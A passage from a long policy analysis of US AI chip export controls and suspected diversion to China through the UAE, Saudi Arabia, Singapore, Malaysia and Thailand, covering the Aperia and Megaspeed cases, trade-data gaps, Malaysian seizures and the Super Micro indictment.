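It is also unclear how firmly the UAE has sided with the United States. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, argued in May 2025 that the Gulf states could keep their leverage only by not becoming too loyal to Washington. Combs reported that the Emirati ambassador has denied that the country is hedging. MGX's investment in a Paris data centre for the French developer Mistral looks like a modest hedge, but it gives the UAE a European option and does not restore its access to a Chinese one.

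The war that helped the UAE win access to the chips has also made them riskier to use there. Two Amazon Web Services facilities in the country were hit in March 2026, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of the affected zones. Just Security estimated that delays, shipping costs and insurance would probably make returns on a new data centre lower in the UAE than in the United States.

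### Saudi Arabia without the upgrade

In November 2025, Saudi Arabia got the same authorisation as the UAE, for 35,000 chips. This was a small start for the Saudi company Humain, which had spoken publicly of 600,000 chips over three years. Humain received at least some of the 35,000 that December. But BIS did not give Saudi Arabia the UAE's new status in July 2026, and no other Middle Eastern country has it, Semafor reported.

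A former senior American official told Middle East Eye that the Saudis "might be a little better" than the UAE, which the official did not expect to be loyal. If Washington had decided on the basis of such doubts about China, Saudi Arabia should have done at least as well as the UAE. G42's work on safeguards may explain some of the difference, but the UAE's part in the war is a more obvious reason for Washington to favour it. Just Security expected Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for similar treatment. BIS would find it harder to refuse them if the main qualification is military support than if it could cite published security standards.

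### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a looser version of the same offer. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to build AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and software, among countries it trusts. Members align their policies with Washington's and can expect investment and closer technological cooperation in return. The founding declaration is not a treaty and does not appear to bind its 24 signatories, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian signatories. The UAE's participation overlaps with its chip bargain, since G42 presented its February 2026 security plan as part of Pax Silica.

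On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed a second declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the nine as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The signatories reaffirmed their cooperation on enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology, and planned five working groups, including one on security.

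| Country | Signed in San Francisco | Licence for ordinary buyers of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes, from 19 November 2026 |
| UAE | Yes | Yes, except for approved buyers |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand | No | Yes, from 19 November 2026 |

Signing did not bring easier access to chips. Singapore signed four days before BIS began requiring licences for most sales there. Malaysia, which had not signed, received the same treatment. Israel also signed. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule immediately disrupted Israeli chip designers that BIS had not already approved, because companies based in Israel cannot qualify for the automatic authorisation open to designers in Taiwan and many allied countries.

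## Singapore: billing hub, fraud cases and Megaspeed

Customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for about 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, which ended in January 2025. Goods shipped to Singapore accounted for only 1 to 2 percent, according to Lim (2025) in *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*.

The gap drew suspicion in early 2025, when American officials were reportedly investigating whether the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Nvidia replied that many customers use Singaporean offices to buy products bound for the United States and other Western countries (Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns*, 2025). Tan See Leng, a trade minister, told parliament that less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue came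 from goods physically delivered to Singapore, mostly for large companies and the government (CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*).

These answers explain the gap but do not rule out diversion, because neither percentage follows a chip to its user.

### Billing, shipping and use

In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to the billing location, even if the eventual customer was somewhere else. It later switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated the earlier years. Nvidia's *Segment Information* shows that, under the new method, customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China brought in only $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* lists $23.7 billion for Singapore under the old method. Even if all the customers behind the $4.4 billion were Singaporean, they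 would account for less than a fifth of that amount, so most of the money billed in Singapore must have come from companies based elsewhere.

The change also raised China's figure from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion. Chinese companies therefore bought at least $7.9 billion of Nvidia products through billing addresses outside China, some of them perhaps in Singapore. The $7.9 billion does not measure smuggling, because Nvidia was also selling Chinese customers products that needed no licence, and its figures do not separate these from products that did.

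Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, according to a Financial Times story that CNA ran as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. That total includes some sales to Taiwan and China.

| What the figure records | Figure for Singapore | What it can show about leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Billing address | $23.7 billion, fiscal 2025 | Where customers handle payment |
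| First delivery of Nvidia's goods | 1–2% of revenue, or under 1% by the minister's count | How much Nvidia sends there, but not where it goes next |
| Customer's headquarters | At most $4.4 billion, fiscal 2025 | Whether the headquarters rule might apply to the direct customer |
| Nvidia subsidiary that booked the sale | $104 billion, 2025 | Very little |

Any of these figures may leave out the sales that matter most, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which resell them. If a Singaporean reseller buys a server from Dell, Nvidia's customer is Dell or one of its suppliers, so the sale may appear under the United States or Taiwan. Investigators need the paperwork and serial numbers of particular servers to find a diversion.

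### Singapore's legal position

Tan told parliament that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers transfers and brokering of sensitive goods. It follows controls that groups of countries or the UN Security Council have agreed on, which do not include the American chip rules.

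Singapore will restrict trade by its own decision, as it did with exports to Russia in 2022, but it declines to enforce a foreign government's rules, which that government can change without asking Singapore. A company that sends a restricted server through Singapore to China may therefore not violate Singapore's export controls, but if it lied in Singapore to get the server, it may have committed fraud there.

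### The Aperia cases

Singapore's police began investigating a group of server buyers after an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Two of them, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, were the chief executive and head of sales of the technology company Aperia International. Police describe the third, Li Ming, as controlling another company, Luxuriate Your Life. Lim, writing in Fortune, put the transactions at about $390 million.

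K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia. He did not know whether the servers had gone any further. According to AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips*, he said that a false statement made in Singapore about their final destination would be an offence under Singaporean law. He also said that the United States had not requested the investigation.

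Police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 Aperia's officers told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers (Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026)). Suppliers ask about end users largely to avoid breaking American export law. In Singapore, a customer who lies about the end user to get the goods can face up to 20 years in prison for fraud, so the country can punish the lie without enforcing that law.

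This approach also means that prosecutors don't have to prove where the servers ended up, which would be difficult from Singapore. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reported that Shanmugam said the government had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information. But the offence requires a false statement, so a buyer who was never asked about the end user, or who told a careless supplier the truth, would not have committed it.

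In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia International's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, with conspiring to deceive Dell (Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026)). In July they brought further charges against all four people, including money laundering charges against the three Aperia officers. They also charged companies for the first time: Aperia International, two related firms and Luxuriate Your Life. Police also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

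On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* reports that the companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud and allege that the two companies had reasonable grounds to know it. Superphi faces six charges and NJ Global 35, while Shi faces 41 for allegedly consenting to the purchases. The charges do not depend on any false statement by Shi or his companies to a supplier, because money laundering law lets prosecutors pursue the next buyer in the chain even if that buyer never dealt with Dell.

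It is unclear how many restricted chips the 917 servers held. They were worth a little over $100 million, or about $109,000 each, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. The Dell servers that went from India to Russia, which have room for eight top-end processors, were worth about $270,000 each, so many of the servers in the Singapore case may have held fewer or cheaper processors. The Singaporean authorities do not claim that every server contained Nvidia chips.

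No court has convicted anyone in the case. Aperia said in July that its companies denied the allegations and that they and Wei were cooperating fully (The Edge Singapore). Wei's lawyer has called the charges mistaken, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). Shi is cooperating, according to his lawyer, and his case returns to court on 4 January 2027.

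### Megaspeed's owners and its chips

Megaspeed International, a Singaporean cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, buys on a much larger scale. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

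Megaspeed has subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and its parent is another Singaporean company, Swiftdata. C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Under the headquarters rule, sales to Megaspeed needed a licence if its ultimate parent was based in China, even if no chip left Malaysia. Having Chinese shareholders would not be enough to trigger this requirement.

The number of chips Megaspeed has is also uncertain. Its recorded imports were at least 136,000, but Nvidia counted about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is as large as a country's default quota under the Diffusion Rule.

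The price per chip does not settle which chip count is right. If the $4.6 billion bought 136,000 chips, they cost about $34,000 each, almost exactly what the H100s in the Indian shipments would have cost if every server was full. If it bought 86,000, they cost about $53,000 each. The Blackwell chips in the Indonesian data centre cost about $43,000 each, so an order with many newer chips and a lot of networking equipment could come close to the higher price.

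Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could ordinary record-keeping. Import records can count the same hardware twice if one affiliate sends it to another. They may also cover a different period from Nvidia's count, and Nvidia may not know about every chip a customer buys through a server maker. Showing that chips are missing would require comparing the serial numbers of the imported hardware with those of the machines in the data centres.

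The company says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to inventory all its processors and assess its compliance. The inventory could settle the matter if the firm publishes the serial numbers or gives them to investigators. But the company is paying for the review, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many processors it owned, which models they were or what American inspectors had examined.

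The Information, a technology news site, reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. It linked Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix to the network. Reuters could not verify this allegation, according to Outlook India. The total is more than 100,000 above Megaspeed's recorded imports, so if it is accurate, either other companies must have supplied many of the chips or the import records must be badly incomplete. The Information also described Chinese customers renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

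By mid-November 2026, neither Singapore's investigations nor Malaysia's inquiry into Speedmatrix had found that hardware reached China.

### Two investigations and a late blacklisting

American authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Singapore began its own in February 2025. It says it learned of the American interest only on 24 June, when BIS officers came to check on chips Megaspeed had already received. Singapore's police were investigating whether servers that Megaspeed and other companies had sent to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore.

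The police needed records from abroad to test those declarations. The Ministry of Home Affairs said that Super Micro had given "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI had produced little, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. This is Singapore's account, but it points to a weakness in relying on fraud law, because the supplier that may have been deceived holds much of the evidence and may not want its own checks scrutinised.

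In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that a former Megaspeed managing director had committed offences connected with the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

The US government was also slow to act. In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)). BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

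By then the case had become a political problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned for about two weeks after reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had not blacklisted Megaspeed and questioned whether Nvidia had checked its customer properly. A Republican senator, Pete Ricketts, proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. The timing suggests that this pressure prompted the listing, although the criminal investigation may also have produced evidence that is not public.

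The listing covers Megaspeed, its parent, three Malaysian subsidiaries and one in Thailand. It also includes Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users, a lower standard than proof that they had done so. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply any of the seven. The companies may also struggle to get spare parts, but the listing does not take away the chips they already have.

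Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing might not cover all foreign-made chips, because BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to extend such bans. A BIS spokesperson rejected this, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever the chip was made (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). The disagreement matters less now because most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand have needed a licence anyway since 19 November.

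### Neutral law and a trusted hub

The day after the listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use it as a "conduit" for getting around them. His government is working with Washington on a way to share information so that the United States can enforce the controls itself, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

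Singapore has reasons to stop short of enforcing US chip export controls itself. It wants to trade with both the United States and China, and if it enforced US controls on request, China could ask it to enforce Chinese controls too. Its customs officers would also have had to keep up with US rules that changed repeatedly between 2022 and 2026.

But Singapore's business depends on foreign companies and governments trusting the firms based there. Wong has warned about "Singapore-washing", in which companies use a Singaporean base to hide their Chinese links. The suspicion can also hurt companies not accused of smuggling. After the November rule, Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to Singapore and three of its neighbours. The Financial Times reported that some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that planned to rent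 computing power to ByteDance. The new licence requirement applied to Singapore despite its fraud prosecutions.

The prosecutions show that a country can hedge between the United States and China and still act against suspected diversion. Singapore raided the server buyers in the same month it began investigating Megaspeed. It has since charged six companies, though it has not adopted the American controls.

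Singapore has less power over chips that its companies buy for use abroad. According to HeadTopics' *PM Wong Warns Against Singapore-Washing Amid Nvidia Megaspeed Probe*, Wong said Singapore could check chips in its own data centres and help American officials do so, but could not see how buyers used chips in other countries. Some of those chips never enter Singapore. Singapore's police can examine the buyer's contracts and bank accounts, but officials in Malaysia would have to look for the servers.

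## Malaysia: data centres, transit permits and seizures

American officials believed that the servers in the Singapore fraud case had passed through Malaysia on their way to China. In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said investigators had found no evidence that the servers had reached the Malaysian data centre named as their destination. Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and he warned that enforcement was harder than it sounded, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025).

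Malaysia has since introduced a permit rule for AI chips, and its customs officers have stopped two large shipments of AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. But on 1 December 2026 the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the government did not know who was importing the chips (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

### Data centres, factories and free zones

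Most AI servers that enter Malaysia may well stay there. Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore, attracted more than $25 billion of data centre investment in the 18 months to March 2025, from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese group ByteDance. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) put the country's capacity in mid-2025 at about 1.3 gigawatts, with another 3 gigawatts under development. According to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, total investment since 2021 had reached nearly $100 billion by November 2026. The government had approved 117 projects, 55 of which were running.

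Malaysia also makes servers. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and Super Micro began shipping from a new plant there at the end of 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month (TrendForce (2025)). Servers shipped out of Johor may therefore have been made there.

TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported that Malaysia imported $4.9 billion of graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. These figures are rough because they come from a social media post citing Taiwanese data. TrendForce put Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* put them at $1.9 billion. Even the lower figure was more than four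 times that of a year earlier. Some buyers were probably rushing to get hardware before the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline in May.

The import figures alone don't show that Malaysia bought more chips than its data centres could use. At the $43,000 per chip that the Indonesian buyer paid for Blackwells, $6.45 billion buys about 150,000 chips. Just Security estimated for the Gulf that 35,000 such chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre, so 150,000 would need roughly 430 megawatts. That is far less than the capacity Malaysia had under development, but a third of its capacity at the time, much of which already served ordinary cloud customers.

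In 2024 China was Malaysia's largest trading partner for the sixteenth year running, and the United States was its third largest, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics*. Malaysia also fits the definition of a connector country. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia more than doubled in 2025, to $3.4 billion, while direct imports from the United States fell by over a third, to about $2 billion.

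Much of this trade uses free zones, where goods can be stored, moved between containers and shipped out again without formally entering the country. Traders like them because they pay no local duties on goods only passing through. According to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026), smugglers use the zones to disguise where a shipment came from before sending it on.

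### A gap of $3.2 billion

Mirror statistics, which exposed the goods that disappeared on the way to Kyrgyzstan, also show a large gap between Malaysia and China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, compared the two countries' records of the server trade in 2024 and 2025:

- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia.
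- Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.
- The difference is 3.8 − 0.6 = $3.2 billion.

Malaysia recorded about $1 of server exports to China for every $6 of servers that China recorded importing from Malaysia. Unlike in the Kyrgyz case, the exporter recorded less than the importer.

Some ordinary causes of such gaps are too small to explain this one. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, and exporting countries leave them out. If these costs added 10 percent, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion. Servers that leave in December and arrive in January appear as exports in one year and imports in the next, but over two years this affects only shipments at the start and end of the period.

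Trade through a third territory could matter more. China generally attributes imports to the country where they were made. If a Johor factory sold servers to a Hong Kong distributor, which resold them to a Shanghai company, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Hong Kong. That trade would be legal if the processors were too weak to need an American licence. The two customs services may also classify the same machine differently, such as a server in China and computer parts in Malaysia.

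Other Chinese trade figures have unexplained gaps. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* examined Chinese exports to nine countries, including Malaysia. It suggested tariffs, pandemic disruption, factories moving abroad and measurement drift as possible causes of a shift that began in 2020, but warned that mirror data alone could not separate them. The study covers exports from China, so its explanations may not apply to servers entering the country.

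Juniewicz considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction because a smuggler mainly needs to deceive officials in Malaysia, where the shipment can break both American and Malaysian rules. The Chinese importer has less reason to hide that the goods are servers. In both of the 2026 airport seizures, Malaysian officers found servers declared as components. If those shipments had got through, they would not have appeared among Malaysia's server exports.

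The comparison does not show which processors the servers contained. If the whole gap consisted of eight-processor servers costing $270,000 each, as Dell's H100 servers did in the Indian shipments, it would amount to about 11,900 servers and 95,000 chips, nearly twice the Diffusion Rule's default three-year quota for a country. The true number could be far lower if many of the servers held ordinary processors. It could also be higher, because the comparison misses servers that China recorded as coming from elsewhere or did not record at all.

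### The permit rule of July 2025

In June 2025 Malaysia did not treat Nvidia-powered servers as controlled goods under its Strategic Trade Act 2010, as The Diplomat pointed out. On 14 July the trade ministry began requiring a permit for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips (The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports*).

The directive behind the announcement is less sweeping. It relies on section 12 of the act, a catch-all control that lets the ministry regulate goods on no control list if someone may use them for weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Baker McKenzie sets out how it works:

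1. A company planning to export certain AI chips, or move them through Malaysia, has to consider how the recipient will use them. The duty to notify applies if the company knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips may support work on weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. It also covers transactions with anyone engaged in such work.
2. The company must then notify the ministry at least 30 days in advance.
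3. The ministry decides whether to allow the movement, subject to a permit.
4. The permit application must include a re-export licence from the country the chips originally came from, and the manufacturer's export classification.

The ministry largely copied its list of chips from the American rules, including the TPP thresholds. Although the ministry referred to American chips, the directive does not limit the duty to them.

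The fourth step gives American licensing some force in Malaysia, because a company cannot complete a permit application for an Nvidia server without the American paperwork. Austria's controls in the 1980s worked similarly.

But a company reaches that step only if it has reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. A trader sending H100s to a Chinese shopping app could argue that it had no such reason. BIS links AI chips to these weapons because of what the chips make possible, while the Malaysian test concerns a particular shipment. Baker McKenzie thought it unclear how closely the ministry would examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

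Malaysia could remove this difficulty by adding the chips to its Strategic Items List, because listed goods need a permit whatever their use. The ministry described the July rule as a way to close gaps while it considered listing the chips.

The day after the directive, the ministry said it had found no illegal trade in advanced AI chips (Kamel, *MITI*, 2025). It had been looking into a report that Chinese engineers were using Malaysian data centres to build AI models (Fortune, 2025). By October, however, American officials believed that Malaysia was one of a handful of countries where organised groups moved banned chips to China (Free Malaysia Today, *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton proposed that the Commerce Department help Malaysia check who really owned new data centres (MeriTalk).

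### Two seizures at the airport

On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting the free zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The shipment was worth 52.9 million ringgit (about US$13 million), and its papers described it as "computer components" in transit. The airport's customs director said that sending the servers on to another Asian country would have required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline gives the value in Singapore dollars.

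On 15 October, officers in the same zone found 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, declared as electric components. This shipment also lacked a permit, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs linked it to a syndicate that it suspects of five smuggling attempts, including the one in June. In each case, customs called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment, to help with the investigation.

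The servers seized in October were worth about $407,000 each, compared with $180,000 in June, so they probably held newer processors or more of them. Customs has not named the chips, their maker or the countries involved, saying only that both shipments were going from one Asian country to another. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* describes China as the most likely destination. That is reasonable given the demand there, but no Malaysian official has confirmed it.

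In October 2026 American prosecutors charged the owner of a computer supplier with conspiring to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore. They allege that 27 servers worth $7.6 million went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China, and that the scheme relied on false documents about the end user. No court has ruled on the charges (Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*).

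The two airport seizures show that Malaysia will stop servers even if they never formally enter the country. The seized servers were worth about $25 million in total, less than 1 percent of the gap in the trade figures for the previous two years. Customs officers have caught very little of the smuggling if it accounts for most of that gap, but they may have caught a larger share if most of the gap was ordinary trade.

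### The rack that reached Shanghai

The 72-chip rack that Gigabyte sold to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 was a sample unit, according to The Rakyat Post. Gigabyte believes it later delivered more equipment to the same customer in small quantities. It has asked the customer, which it has not named, for an explanation, and says it will stop supplies if the customer broke its promise not to divert the equipment.

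Bloomberg's reporters identified the rack from serial numbers in Chinese documents. According to Chinese central bank records found separately by Reuters, companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to raise finance. Much of that equipment was listed at the same Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says the executive left in August 2025 (The Straits Times).

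The matching serial numbers are better evidence than the trade figures because they link one rack delivered in Malaysia to a data centre in Shanghai. They do not show who moved it or how. It could have gone directly from Malaysia or through another country, and the sender could have declared it as something else.

Gigabyte delivered the rack months after Malaysia announced its permit rule, and says it told customers not to rent the computing power to Chinese-backed companies. The rack reached China despite the rule and the customer's promise, and this became public only when journalists obtained the Chinese documents.

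### Whether Malaysian law forbids re-export

Malaysia has reportedly admitted that it has no specific laws against physically re-exporting chips, which seems to contradict both the permit rule and the seizures. The Rakyat Post does not quote an official making this admission. Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, has instead pointed to the Strategic Trade Act and the additional requirements for AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*.

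The two positions are compatible if a "specific" law means one that forbids sending AI chips to a buyer the United States has not approved. Malaysia has a general act and a directive that applies it to chips when someone suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. It can also act against false customs declarations, which both seized shipments apparently had. But a company that truthfully declared its Nvidia servers and sent them to an ordinary Chinese business might have broken only American law.

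Johari's comments on 12 November 2026 support this reading. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, and that the digital ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against this (The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026)). The ministry would hardly need the review if he thought the July 2025 directive clearly covered such cases. Within a week, though, Johari said he had not yet seen documents showing that any data centre tenant had traded chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse" (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*).

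Malaysia has even less power over chips that stay in the country. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that Johari, when asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, said he could not see which law to use against a company that bought GPUs for its own data centres. Malaysia was nonetheless investigating the subsidiary by 18 November.

### The 2025 trade agreement

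Malaysia also made broader promises to the United States in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the two governments signed on 26 October 2025 during President Trump's visit to Kuala Lumpur. The United States kept a 19 percent tariff on most Malaysian goods but exempted some. In return, Malaysia offered American exporters better access to its market and accepted a chapter on economic and national security.

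Under that chapter, Malaysia would cooperate with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. If the United States restricted imports from another country on security grounds, Malaysia would adopt a measure with an equivalent effect, or agree on a timetable for one, to address a shared concern. Singapore, by contrast, refuses to enforce another country's unilateral controls.

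Opposition politicians and the former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad said the agreement gave up Malaysia's independence. Tengku Zafrul replied that Malaysia would act only on security concerns it shared, and through its own laws. The critics had a point about the text, because it is hard to commit to following another country's restrictions and still trade closely with both the United States and China. But signing the agreement did not change Malaysian law, and the agreement could not take effect until each government had completed its own procedures, so customs officers gained no new grounds for inspecting shipments.

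### Answering the November 2026 rule

When BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, ministers did not contest its right to do so. Johari said anyone who wanted American GPUs for a data centre had to follow American rules. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said Malaysia would comply while it discussed the rule with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. After BIS blacklisted several companies that month, the government also promised to tell data centres not to host or serve them.

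Malaysia is preparing rules that would require data centres to report who operates them, how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. Johari later said the requirement would cover only GPUs subject to American controls. The digital ministry expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027, so for now the government depends largely on what companies agree to tell it.

Malaysia's ministry did not have details of the operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said operators had never had to disclose these details and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators may not know who is using the chips, because in a colocation centre the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers, which they may rent to others.

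A count of imported GPUs would help only if officials could compare it with the GPUs installed in the data centre. Electricity use gives a rough check, since a data centre that imported thousands of processors but used little power would look suspicious. But Tom's Hardware, as cited by The Vanguard USA, called it "virtually impossible" to count processors from power use alone. Johari did not say whether companies would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, a tenant could send new chips abroad and leave older ones running in their place.

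Johari has asked the United States and Nvidia for lists of buyers. The request is sensible because suppliers know at least their first customer, and Malaysian customs records do not reliably separate AI servers from other computers. However, the lists would not always identify the final user, as Gigabyte's sale showed.

The economic cost of the American rule looks modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case it could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027. That case assumes that data centre operations are disrupted for six months and that companies postpone a quarter of the construction already under way. The government expects growth of 4.8 to 5.3 percent in 2026. The effect is probably small partly because much of the money spent on a data centre goes on imported equipment, which adds nothing to Malaysian output.

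The government still has reason to reassure investors. Data centre and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion ringgit of the 350.4 billion in investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Johari told operators to go ahead with their projects, since the restrictions affected only the most advanced American chips.

Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* argues that Southeast Asian governments risk losing American technology if they are lax and Chinese investment if they are too strict. It credits Malaysia with acting faster than its neighbours, and argues that many governments in the region are held back more by a shortage of expertise and staff than by a lack of will. Malaysia's seizures and its requests for buyer lists are consistent with that view. But such a shortage does less to explain Malaysia's delay in adding AI chips to the Strategic Items List, because its ministry had already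 done much of the technical work when it copied the American definitions into a directive.

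## Thailand: the Super Micro case

American prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, and passed many of them on to customers in China. The purchase was worth about 100 times as much as the servers that Malaysian customs officers seized in 2026, which were worth about $25 million. One of the three defendants helped to found Super Micro. Prosecutors did not name the buyer in the indictment, but journalists have identified it as OBON Corp, a firm in Bangkok.

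### What prosecutors allege

Prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, then a senior vice president and board member at Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". All three were charged with conspiring to break export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The export control charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

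The alleged scheme had three steps, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*:

1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at the Southeast Asian buyer, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro delivered the servers to Company-1, often after assembling them in the United States and shipping them through Taiwan.
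3. Company-1 used a logistics firm to repack the servers and send them to China.

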